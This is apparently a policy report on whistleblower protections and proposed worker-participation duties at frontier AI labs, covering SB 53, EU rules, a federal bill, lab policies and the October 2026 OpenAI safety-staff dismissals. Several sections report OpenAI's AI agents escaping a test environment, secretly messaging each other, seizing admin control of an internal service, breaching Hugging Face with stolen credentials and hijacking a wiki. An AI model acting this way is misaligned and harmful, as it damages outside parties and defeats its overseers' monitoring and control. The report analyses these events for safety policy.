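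The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Companies that follow its safety chapter inform workers of their whistleblower policy every year and do not retaliate against anyone who gives the AI Office information about systemic risks. The chapter also mentions two signs of a healthy risk culture: staff can challenge decisions about these risks, and they report in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. This comes closer to consultation than anything in SB 53, but a company can probably satisfy it without asking staff about any particular model.

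Google DeepMind's staff in London are outside the EU. British whistleblowing law protects workers who report a danger to the health or safety of any individual, a far lower threshold than California's, but it does not require the company to set up a reporting channel.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier developers in much the same way as SB 53 but has no employee channel of its own. Employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which also protects contractors and covers reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety.

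Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with co-sponsors from both parties. It was still a bill in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged legislators to strengthen it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse the bill's text in more detail in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for such laws.

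The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Workers could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, which is clearer than SB 53's undefined "federal authority". A worker who won a retaliation case could get their job back and receive double back pay.

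The authors support the bill but find several gaps:

- It does not protect staff at outside organisations that evaluate a lab's models without being its contractors.
- It does not protect reports that a lab has broken a state law, such as SB 53.
- It does not deal with unvested shares or work visas, both of which give a lab power over its employees.
- It contains no fine for retaliation. The authors propose up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be at least $5 million for any company above SB 53's revenue threshold.

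The bill protects reports of an employer's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, a phrase Gitau and colleagues also object to. They point out that the employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that the employer could cite any response, however cosmetic. An empty reply can satisfy California's refinery rule too, but under this bill the worker could also lose their protection because of it.

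The bill would forbid retaliation but would not require any lab to run a reporting system.

### The labs' own policies

Company policies go further than the law in some respects. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, lets staff take a concern to a manager, the legal or personnel department, or an anonymous hotline. It forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith and confirms that employees may go to government agencies.

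Anthropic made its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. In the October 2024 version, the company promised a process for anonymously reporting possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for reports about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. That last promise covers speech that neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law would protect.

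Google DeepMind's equivalent document, the Frontier Safety Framework, covers model capabilities and safeguards but does not set up a reporting channel for staff. Staff do have the general code of conduct of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which forbids retaliation and offers a helpline for all kinds of misconduct. A researcher could use the helpline to report a skipped test, but it was built mainly for matters like harassment and bribery.

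A company can rewrite any of these policies. This is a particular weakness in Anthropic's process, which covers breaches of the company's own policy. If Anthropic drops a commitment, its staff can no longer use the process to report breaches of it.

### The Right to Warn letter

Public demand for such channels goes back to 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company backed down after media coverage, and the law would have given him little help.

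In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

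The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments. Two and a half years later, companies and legislators have made partial progress on each.

| What the letter asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | SB 53 bans only agreements that block the reports it protects. Anthropic has promised more. |
| An anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | SB 53 covers the board, and employees can go to regulators separately. No independent organisation has a role. |
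| A culture in which employees can criticise the company openly | The EU code of practice encourages it, but it is hard to enforce. |
| No retaliation for going public with confidential information after other routes fail | The EU directive protects this in some cases. SB 53 does not. |

AI lab employees have no independent organisation to play the role NASA plays in aviation, which is a significant gap. NASA's analysts understand the reports they read and cannot punish anyone. A lab employee with a technical worry can go to managers who may have caused the problem, or to a state Attorney General's office that may lack the expertise to judge it. The obvious alternative is to talk to a non-profit that studies AI safety, but three people lost their jobs in October 2026 because of a dispute over such contacts.

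### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, got six days of access. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that critics said this was too little. METR published its findings in late August.

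Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. This largely means keeping the models' written reasoning readable so people can check it for signs of trouble. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

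OpenAI said an investigation found that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to a company statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it did not disclose the specific violations.

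The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also deny being the source of a September news article about OpenAI's Astra model becoming harder to monitor. Their accounts of the individual dismissals differ:

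- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way.
- Balesni believes that all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
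- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

Later in the month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), which describes the phone checks, also reports that the three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

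The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they also prevent a company from checking what its staff told an outsider. Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect even from friendly outside researchers. But OpenAI has asked people to accept its conclusion without publishing the findings behind it. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers followed their team's informal habits and those habits broke the written rules.

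The company had faced similar disputes before. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It said the main reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its security. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody outside a company can tell whether such a dismissal is retaliation.

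### Whether the law protected the three

All three were probably covered employees under SB 53, since their work was about the risks the Act describes. But the Act does not list METR or Redwood Research among the recipients of protected disclosures. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right.

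His second point is defensible, because a lab could hardly control who received its secrets if the law protected disclosures to any group that called itself a safety organisation. The argument is weaker against protecting disclosures to an auditor the company has invited in. The company has already decided to trust the auditor, and the only question is how much its staff may tell the auditor.

"Whistleblower" is also an awkward word for what the researchers describe. In their letter, they say they were doing authorised work under unclear rules; they do not say they reported wrongdoing to METR. If that is true, they needed clear rules and a fair way to decide whether someone had broken them, which is closer to just culture than to whistleblowing law. Wang in particular describes an honest mistake that she reported at once. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee with an employee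 representative would have considered a case like that, but OpenAI investigated and decided on its own.

The three also say that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak up. This is plausible, but the three are not neutral, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right about what happened.

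### The official response

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked it to explain by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Companies are not obliged to answer letters from members of Congress. California's Attorney General had already issued a subpoena to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but both concern the companies' conduct more generally, not these dismissals.

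In Constantin's account of the letter, the legislators cite the New York Times as reporting that two other employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Catching a breach in a replay is easier than catching it live, but the result suggests that the employees had identified something worth fixing.

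If this account is accurate, the two employees had a channel, since they reached the people in charge and got an answer. SB 53 might not have covered their warning, because a break-in at one company is unlikely to kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. It could have applied if they had reason to fear something worse or if the poor monitoring broke OpenAI's own framework. Even then, the law would have protected them from retaliation but would not have required the executives to slow the tests down or give evidence for refusing.

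### The five entitlements at AI labs

Of the five entitlements that safety rules can give workers, AI lab employees have part of one.

| Entitlement | Do lab employees have it? | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Barely | Staff can read the frameworks and risk reports that companies publish, as anyone can. They have no right to see the underlying test results. |
| To be consulted | No | Updates under SB 53 follow a report that an employee has already made. No law requires a lab to ask its staff before it releases a model. |
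| To take part | No | Safety staff test models and work with auditors because the company assigns them to, and it can reassign or dismiss them. |
| To report in confidence | Partly | SB 53 gives covered employees at large developers an anonymous process. The EU requires confidential channels and has the AI Office's tool. |
| To stop work | No | Employees can report a dangerous release but cannot halt it or require a pause while someone investigates. |

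EU employers must consult workers on health and safety, but only on the workers' own safety at work. The right to report in confidence is also narrower than in aviation. SB 53 and the EU directive protect people who reveal a danger or a breach, but neither offers the leniency that encourages pilots to admit mistakes. A researcher who accidentally ran a dangerous test without monitoring would have good reason to keep quiet. If the researcher did report it, no organisation like NASA would remove the researcher's name and warn the other labs.

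## The industrial duties applied to the release of an AI model

Rules for refineries, oil platforms and airlines already contain most of the provisions needed to give lab employees the entitlements they lack. The illustrative rule here combines those provisions for one kind of decision, the release of a new model. No government or lab is known to have proposed it in this form. Its duties come from existing rules, but the time periods, thresholds and recipients are invented unless a source is named. The rule would apply to large frontier developers as California's SB 53 defines them.

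### An invented case

Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees and 1,000 contractors plans to release a model in 30 days. Its published framework requires extra safeguards if the model can solve half of a set of tasks related to making biological weapons. In the lab's test, the model solved 12 per cent. An engineer who maintains the testing software sees from the logs that the model had only one attempt at each task. The engineer thinks one attempt was too few, because someone misusing the model could try many times.

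The score alone cannot settle whether the engineer is right. If the model had a 12 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would solve 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72 per cent, of the tasks at least once. If it always solved the same 12 per cent and always failed the rest, ten attempts would still solve 12 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere between, so the lab has to repeat the test to find out which side of the threshold the model is on. (Even 72 per cent would overstate the danger if users could not tell which attempt was correct.)

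Something similar has happened at a real lab. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of changes to its safety policy that by October 2024 some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. It also finished one round of evaluations three days late while its teams improved their methods, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

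### Consultation before the decision

Under the illustrative rule, the lab would consult its staff on four documents.

| Document | When the lab consults staff |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | At least 30 days before a change takes effect |
| Test plan for a new model | Before dangerous-capability testing begins |
| Draft risk assessment, with the test results | At least 14 days before release |
| Proposed release decision | At least three days before release |

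Consultation on the test plan takes the least work, because the engineer could have asked for more attempts before anyone ran the test. The lab skipped that step here, but it shares the draft risk assessment as soon as it sets the release date, 30 days before the release.

Management would still decide, but it could reject a written objection only on one of the four grounds that OSHA's 1993 clarifications allow for rejecting a hazard analysis team's recommendation. Those grounds do not include meeting a launch date. The lab could argue that a second test was unnecessary for safety, but it would have to explain why one attempt per task was enough.

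The closest existing practice is in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026. The company seeks internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision, and then to the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors can see what staff objected to. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not mention staff feedback on those analyses. The policy also does not commit the company to replying to any feedback.

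### Which results staff could see

The engineer noticed the problem only because reading logs was part of the job. The rule would let all staff see how the lab ran each dangerous-capability test, including the number of attempts, the tools available to the model, the time spent, the scores and any known weaknesses. It would not give them the model's weights, its training methods, or its answers to questions about weapons.

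Anthropic promises to share final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. The company had 5,567 employees in July, according to LinkedIn figures reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026), so 200 is under 4 per cent of its staff. Because the reports are final, most readers would see them too late to change the assessment.

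Confidentiality agreements would work much as they do under the US process safety standard. The lab could require staff to sign one, but could not use it to withhold test information from people entitled to see it, or to stop them from discussing that information with a representative, a regulator or the reporting body described below. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A weak test may not violate any law, so the rule would need its own immunity. LawAI also warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies take competitors' secrets by hiring their staff, which is a good reason to name the permitted recipients.

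Labs would keep their security compartments. Anthropic's 2024 security plans, for example, included several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. The rule would require a lab to clear at least two staff representatives for every compartment that contains safety tests. An engineer without access could then ask one of the representatives to check the logs.

### Representatives in a lab without a union

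The invented lab has no union, so its workforce would elect representatives by secret ballot. Copying the British offshore regulations exactly would not work well, because they allow at most 40 people per constituency. The lab's 6,000 workers would need at least 150 representatives, which is a lot of people to trust with sensitive results. With constituencies of up to 300, the lab would need 20, but each representative would speak for people in many different jobs.

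Contractors could vote and stand for election if they expected to spend more than four weeks training models, testing them or building safeguards. This would include many of the testers SB 53 leaves out. An expert hired for two days could not vote but could still report a concern. Research leads could take part even if they supervised others, but executives who decide on releases could not.

Congress would be better placed than California to create such a council. A federal law could state that a council limited to model safety is not a "labor organization", which would remove the risk that the lab was unlawfully running one. A state law could be challenged with the argument California's refiners made, that rules on employee representatives interfere with federal labour law.

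### Where a confidential report would go

The engineer may not want to object openly. Under the rule, lab workers could report confidentially to a public body with technical staff and no power to punish anyone. The body would know the engineer's name, ask any questions it had, and send the lab a version of the report without the name within one day. The lab's safety officer would have to reply with reasons within five days of the original report, and the body would pass the reply on to the engineer.

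If the details would still identify the engineer, the body could instead ask how many attempts the model had in each dangerous-capability test. That would cover the disputed test without revealing which one prompted the question.

Several published proposals call for an outside body of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a voluntary incident reporting hub inspired partly by NASA's aviation reporting system. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would place the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with employees among the expected reporters. ARI argues that NIST has the expertise, does not regulate companies and has excellent relationships with industry. An employee who fears a lab might find those relationships less reassuring than the labs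 would. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also wants reports to go to an independent external body, but would make some of them compulsory.

Experience in other industries gives some support for keeping this body separate from the regulator. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine industries and found that systems rarely combine learning with punishment, because the two goals often require opposite designs. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who proposes separating incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from liability and creating independent investigators.

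However, a system limited to incidents could miss the engineer's concern. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. A weak test before release is closer to what they call an "issue", a condition that could lead to an incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) that not every near miss or worrying signal will meet the threshold for formal reporting. The illustrative body would therefore accept concerns about test methods, much as US airlines' internal systems accept reports of hazards before anything has gone wrong.

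The industry's proposal would not help the engineer either. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, announced a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example and describes confidential reporting of security incidents and near misses. But SAFE would rely on organisations to report, so the lab would have to decide to report its own weak test. Cybersecurity Dive reports that organisations would have four business days to report an incident and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance behind the plan.

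SAFE also differs in having no public institution in NASA's role, and it would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported his own airspace mistake to NASA, points this out in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He wants individual reports kept confidential and their lessons made public by default. A reader replied that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the limited immunity that encourages pilots to report. The illustrative rule avoids this problem because it protects individuals who report honest mistakes, including whoever set up the weak test, but not the company.

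### Who could pause a release or a training run

Any worker could recommend delaying a release. Two elected representatives could impose a hold if they had read the lab's reply and stated in writing that the test did not support its conclusion. The requirement for two representatives comes from the British offshore regulations, but those regulations only let representatives make the manager report the danger to an inspector.

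The hold would last until the lab had repeated the test and considered the result, or for 14 days at most. The executive responsible for the launch could not end it early, and representatives could impose only one hold per test. After the hold, a safety committee of the board would decide whether to release the model. The committee could overrule the representatives, but would have to send its reasons to the regulator first.

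A dangerous training run needs a much faster decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a useful precedent, in which the company's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The illustrative rule would apply the same time limit when a person working on the run raised a comparable alarm. The pause would last up to 24 hours, after which the heads of safety and research would have to agree to resume. If they disagreed, the run would stay paused for up to two more days while the chief executive decided.

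Pausing a training run wastes time and expensive computing power, but the lab can normally restart from a saved copy. A pause does not carry the physical dangers of shutting down a refinery quickly. Delaying a release can still reduce safety if the new model is safer than the one already in use.

OpenAI's management paused some training for two weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. It held back the largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of observing a fixed delay. The illustrative 14-day limit is cruder than Toner's standard, but without a limit two representatives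 could block a release indefinitely. The board committee could extend the delay if the lab needed longer.

### A deadline that fits the release schedule

Suppose the engineer reports the weak test on day 4, and the release is still planned for day 30. European aviation law would give the lab until day 34 for a preliminary analysis and, in principle, until about day 96 for the final one.

| | Illustrative rule | SB 53 alone | European aviation deadlines |
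|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Day 9, with reasons | About day 34, as a monthly update | Day 34, as a preliminary analysis for the authority |
| Final result | Day 24 at the latest | No deadline | About day 96 |
| Release before the final result? | Not during a hold | Yes | Yes |

By day 96, the lab might also have released the model's successor. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a schedule that averages about 35 days between releases. At that pace, the next model would come out on day 65.

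The aviation deadlines are not as slow as this comparison suggests, because they cover analysis and follow-up. An airline would tighten loose fuel pump bolts before the next flight. A lab should likewise answer the immediate question before release, but could take 30 days or three months to find out why it ran the test badly and whether other tests had the same fault.

Under the illustrative rule, the lab would reply by day 9 and the representatives could impose a hold on day 10. If the lab took seven days to repeat the test and three to consider the result, it would finish on day 20 and could still release the model on time. If the engineer reported the problem on day 25 instead, the same steps would end on day 41 and the release would be 11 days late, or 15 if the hold ran to its limit. This assumes that the lab could not release the model before replying and giving the representatives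 a day to respond. The rule would therefore give labs a reason to share test results early.

The 14-day minimum for consultation need not lengthen the schedule. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff, that the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Staff could read the draft results during the last two of those four weeks.

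Labs can also do a lot of safety work in a few weeks. OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It then ran more evaluations, confirmed this, strengthened its safeguards and released the model on 3 September, 27 days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Repeating one test is a far smaller job, although OpenAI's speed does not prove that its work was thorough enough.

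### The same engineer under SB 53 alone

Under SB 53 alone, what the engineer could report would depend mostly on how the lab worded its framework. If the lab promised several attempts per task, the engineer could report a breach, and LawAI thinks any employee could most likely do so through the anonymous internal channel. If the lab promised only to "test" the model, a single attempt might comply. The engineer could then report only a catastrophic risk, and only as a covered employee. A score of 12 per cent would make such a risk hard to show.

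Under the illustrative rule, the engineer would only have to explain why the test did not support the lab's conclusion. If the model scored 20 per cent on the repeated test, the lab could release it on day 30, having lost a few days of work because of the engineer's mistake. If it scored 60 per cent, the lab's own framework would require the extra safeguards, and SB 53 would make that requirement enforceable.

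The lab could also let the 14 days run out without repeating the test, and the board committee could approve the release anyway. The engineer would then know no more about the model than under SB 53 alone, but the regulator would have the committee's written reasons before the release.

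## The argument for mandatory participation at AI labs, premise by premise

The illustrative rule would cost labs some time and secrecy, so a law that imposed anything like it would need a good justification. The argument for such a law has five premises:

1. Staff at AI labs learn of serious hazards before executives, regulators or outsiders do.
2. Existing channels do not carry that knowledge to the people who make decisions, because they protect individuals after a disclosure and do not ask staff beforehand.
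3. Participation duties would carry it.
4. The gain would outweigh the cost in leaks, delay, weaker security and misuse of the channel for other grievances.
5. A legal mandate is necessary, because voluntary schemes, stronger whistleblower law and outside evaluators would not be enough.

No one seems to have published the whole argument, although researchers, lawyers and former lab employees hold parts of it. The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. But if a premise is too strong as written, a weaker version may still support a lighter duty.

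### Premise 1: lab staff learn of hazards first

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented test, because OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using an internal service as a message board | On-call responders, who advised that the test need not stop |
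| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of that service | Incident responders, who took it offline |
| 16 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced it |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | OpenAI staff, after an internal alert the day before |

In early July, about 40 days after the internal team saw the messages, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know the message board existed. This supports the premise, at least for early warning signs.

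The breach is evidence against it, because Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before anyone at OpenAI, the company that had caused it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Other incidents that outsiders exposed weaken the premise less than they seem to. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. But Nolan later wrote that the company had reportedly known for months. By early October OpenAI had also alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, and many of them presumably had not known about it.

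An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped from test environments before and that staff always tried to fix the weaknesses, according to The Decoder. This is one person's account, but it fits the timeline. The pattern is harder to establish at other labs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed attacks by their models on real systems during testing, but we cannot tell from this which of their employees knew what beforehand.

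A more lasting difficulty is that AI agents do a growing share of the labs' work. A refinery operator can hear a failing pump, but nobody can watch thousands of agents at once. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had over 70,000 messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. At OpenAI, the alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from monitoring systems.

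Lab staff may be the first to learn of a hazard only because they receive alerts from monitoring software. If the software misses the hazard, they may know no more than an outsider. A right to read the logs would be of little use if the logs were too long for anyone to read, so staff would need to know what the software checks and what it has flagged.

A weaker form of the premise holds. Lab staff are often the first to see early signs of harm, but a victim may discover the harm before they do.

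### Premise 2: existing channels do not carry what they know

Lab researchers do speak publicly. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

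But the letter is weak evidence that staff can disagree with their employers. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aims in a company statement (reproduced by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz), so an OpenAI researcher took little risk by signing. A letter about military AI is better evidence. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on how the armed forces use AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

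In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and warned on X that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. A report to a state Attorney General would probably not have had such an effect.

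This is a serious objection to any claim that labs silence their staff. But all these people expressed general opinions about AI or its uses, and none revealed that a particular test had gone wrong. A researcher who says publicly that AI might kill everyone probably takes less legal risk than one who discloses that a particular test ran without monitoring. LawAI points out that a broad confidentiality agreement can deter a potential whistleblower even when a court might refuse to enforce it.

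Open discussion inside a lab does not reliably pass on such details either. OpenAI's timeline contains no sign that anyone tried to suppress the internal team's observation in May or that the team was afraid to share it. The observation apparently did not reach the leaders who needed it. Stronger protection from retaliation would not have fixed that, because the team may not have thought it had anything to blow the whistle about.

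Informal channels sometimes work. Two other OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach. But they had to raise the problem themselves, and no US law would have required the company to ask them. The premise holds for specific technical knowledge, although general opinions about AI already spread well enough.

### Premise 3: participation duties would carry it

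OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on 7 July is a good case for testing this premise. The company had taken the compromised service offline two days earlier and then added some protections. If OpenAI had been required to investigate near misses, as companies are under the US process safety standard, and to consult the staff who worked with its agents before restarting the tests, the team that saw the messages in May could have told the company's leaders about them.

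Consultation would probably have given the leaders a more accurate picture, but they might have restarted the tests anyway. The on-call responders had already learned of a message board on 27 June and had not thought it necessary to stop. After the restart, the agents escaped by exploiting a different weakness from those OpenAI had just dealt with.

**Disputed hazards.** Refinery engineers can look up a vessel's maximum safe pressure, but AI labs have no agreed equivalent for a model, and experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is. After Coxon's warning, a senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." Even people with very good access can struggle to reach a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that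 both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

Participation duties would best suit narrow questions of fact. Many questions about a release or a test are of this kind, such as whether agents reached the internet, how many attempts a model had at a task, or whether a monitor was running. They are much like the question of whether a pump is leaking. If a lab had to consult its staff on whether AI will cause human extinction, it would probably get a long argument and no decision. Even on the narrower questions, staff would still disagree about what the facts mean, and the company would have to decide.

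Many lab employees own shares in their employer, so a delay may cost them money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the lab they evaluate. If shares would bias an evaluator, they would probably also bias an elected staff representative.

Shares can also make someone more careful, up to a point. Suppose an engineer has $1 million in shares. A two-week delay would reduce their value by 0.5 per cent, or $5,000, and a serious accident would halve it, costing the engineer $500,000. On money alone, the engineer should favour the delay if it removes more than a 1 per cent chance of the accident. But if the accident also did $10 billion of damage to strangers, that would affect the share price only if the company had to pay for the damage or lost business because of it, and only by that amount. The shares would therefore give the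 engineer too little financial reason to prevent harm to the public.

Refinery workers have a similar conflict of interest, since a long shutdown could threaten their jobs. Participation duties have never depended on workers having no stake in the outcome. Lab employees' equity is a better argument against relying on them alone, or giving them the final decision, than against asking them what they know.

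Refinery workers can claim a say in safety partly because their own lives are at stake. If the main danger of an AI model is that a stranger will use it to make a weapon, the people who train it have no such special claim, and the case for consulting them rests almost entirely on what they know.

That is enough reason to let them see test records, join review teams and report problems, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should accept. A regulator could represent the public better than an elected engineer, and the Federal Aviation Administration already has a seat on the committees that consider reports from airline staff.

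Labs could also consult their employees without learning much. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report drew on a survey about its staff's use of its models. METR (2026) concluded that the cited results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the wording and level of detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from such surveys. A law that only required labs to consult employees might produce many more surveys like this.

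A duty to give evidence when rejecting a written objection would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. Asking people about things they have seen would also help. "Did this test run with monitoring?" is a better question for an engineer than "How much faster does the model make your work?" But consultation often failed on British offshore installations despite detailed regulations, so better-drafted rules would not solve the whole problem.

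Participation duties would probably bring some hazards to management's attention, as confidential reporting has done on American railways. Nobody has tested whether they would improve a lab's decisions, so the premise holds only in a weaker form.

### Premise 4: the gain outweighs the cost

No lab seems to have published an objection to participation duties themselves, but several of their likely drawbacks have come up in related disputes.

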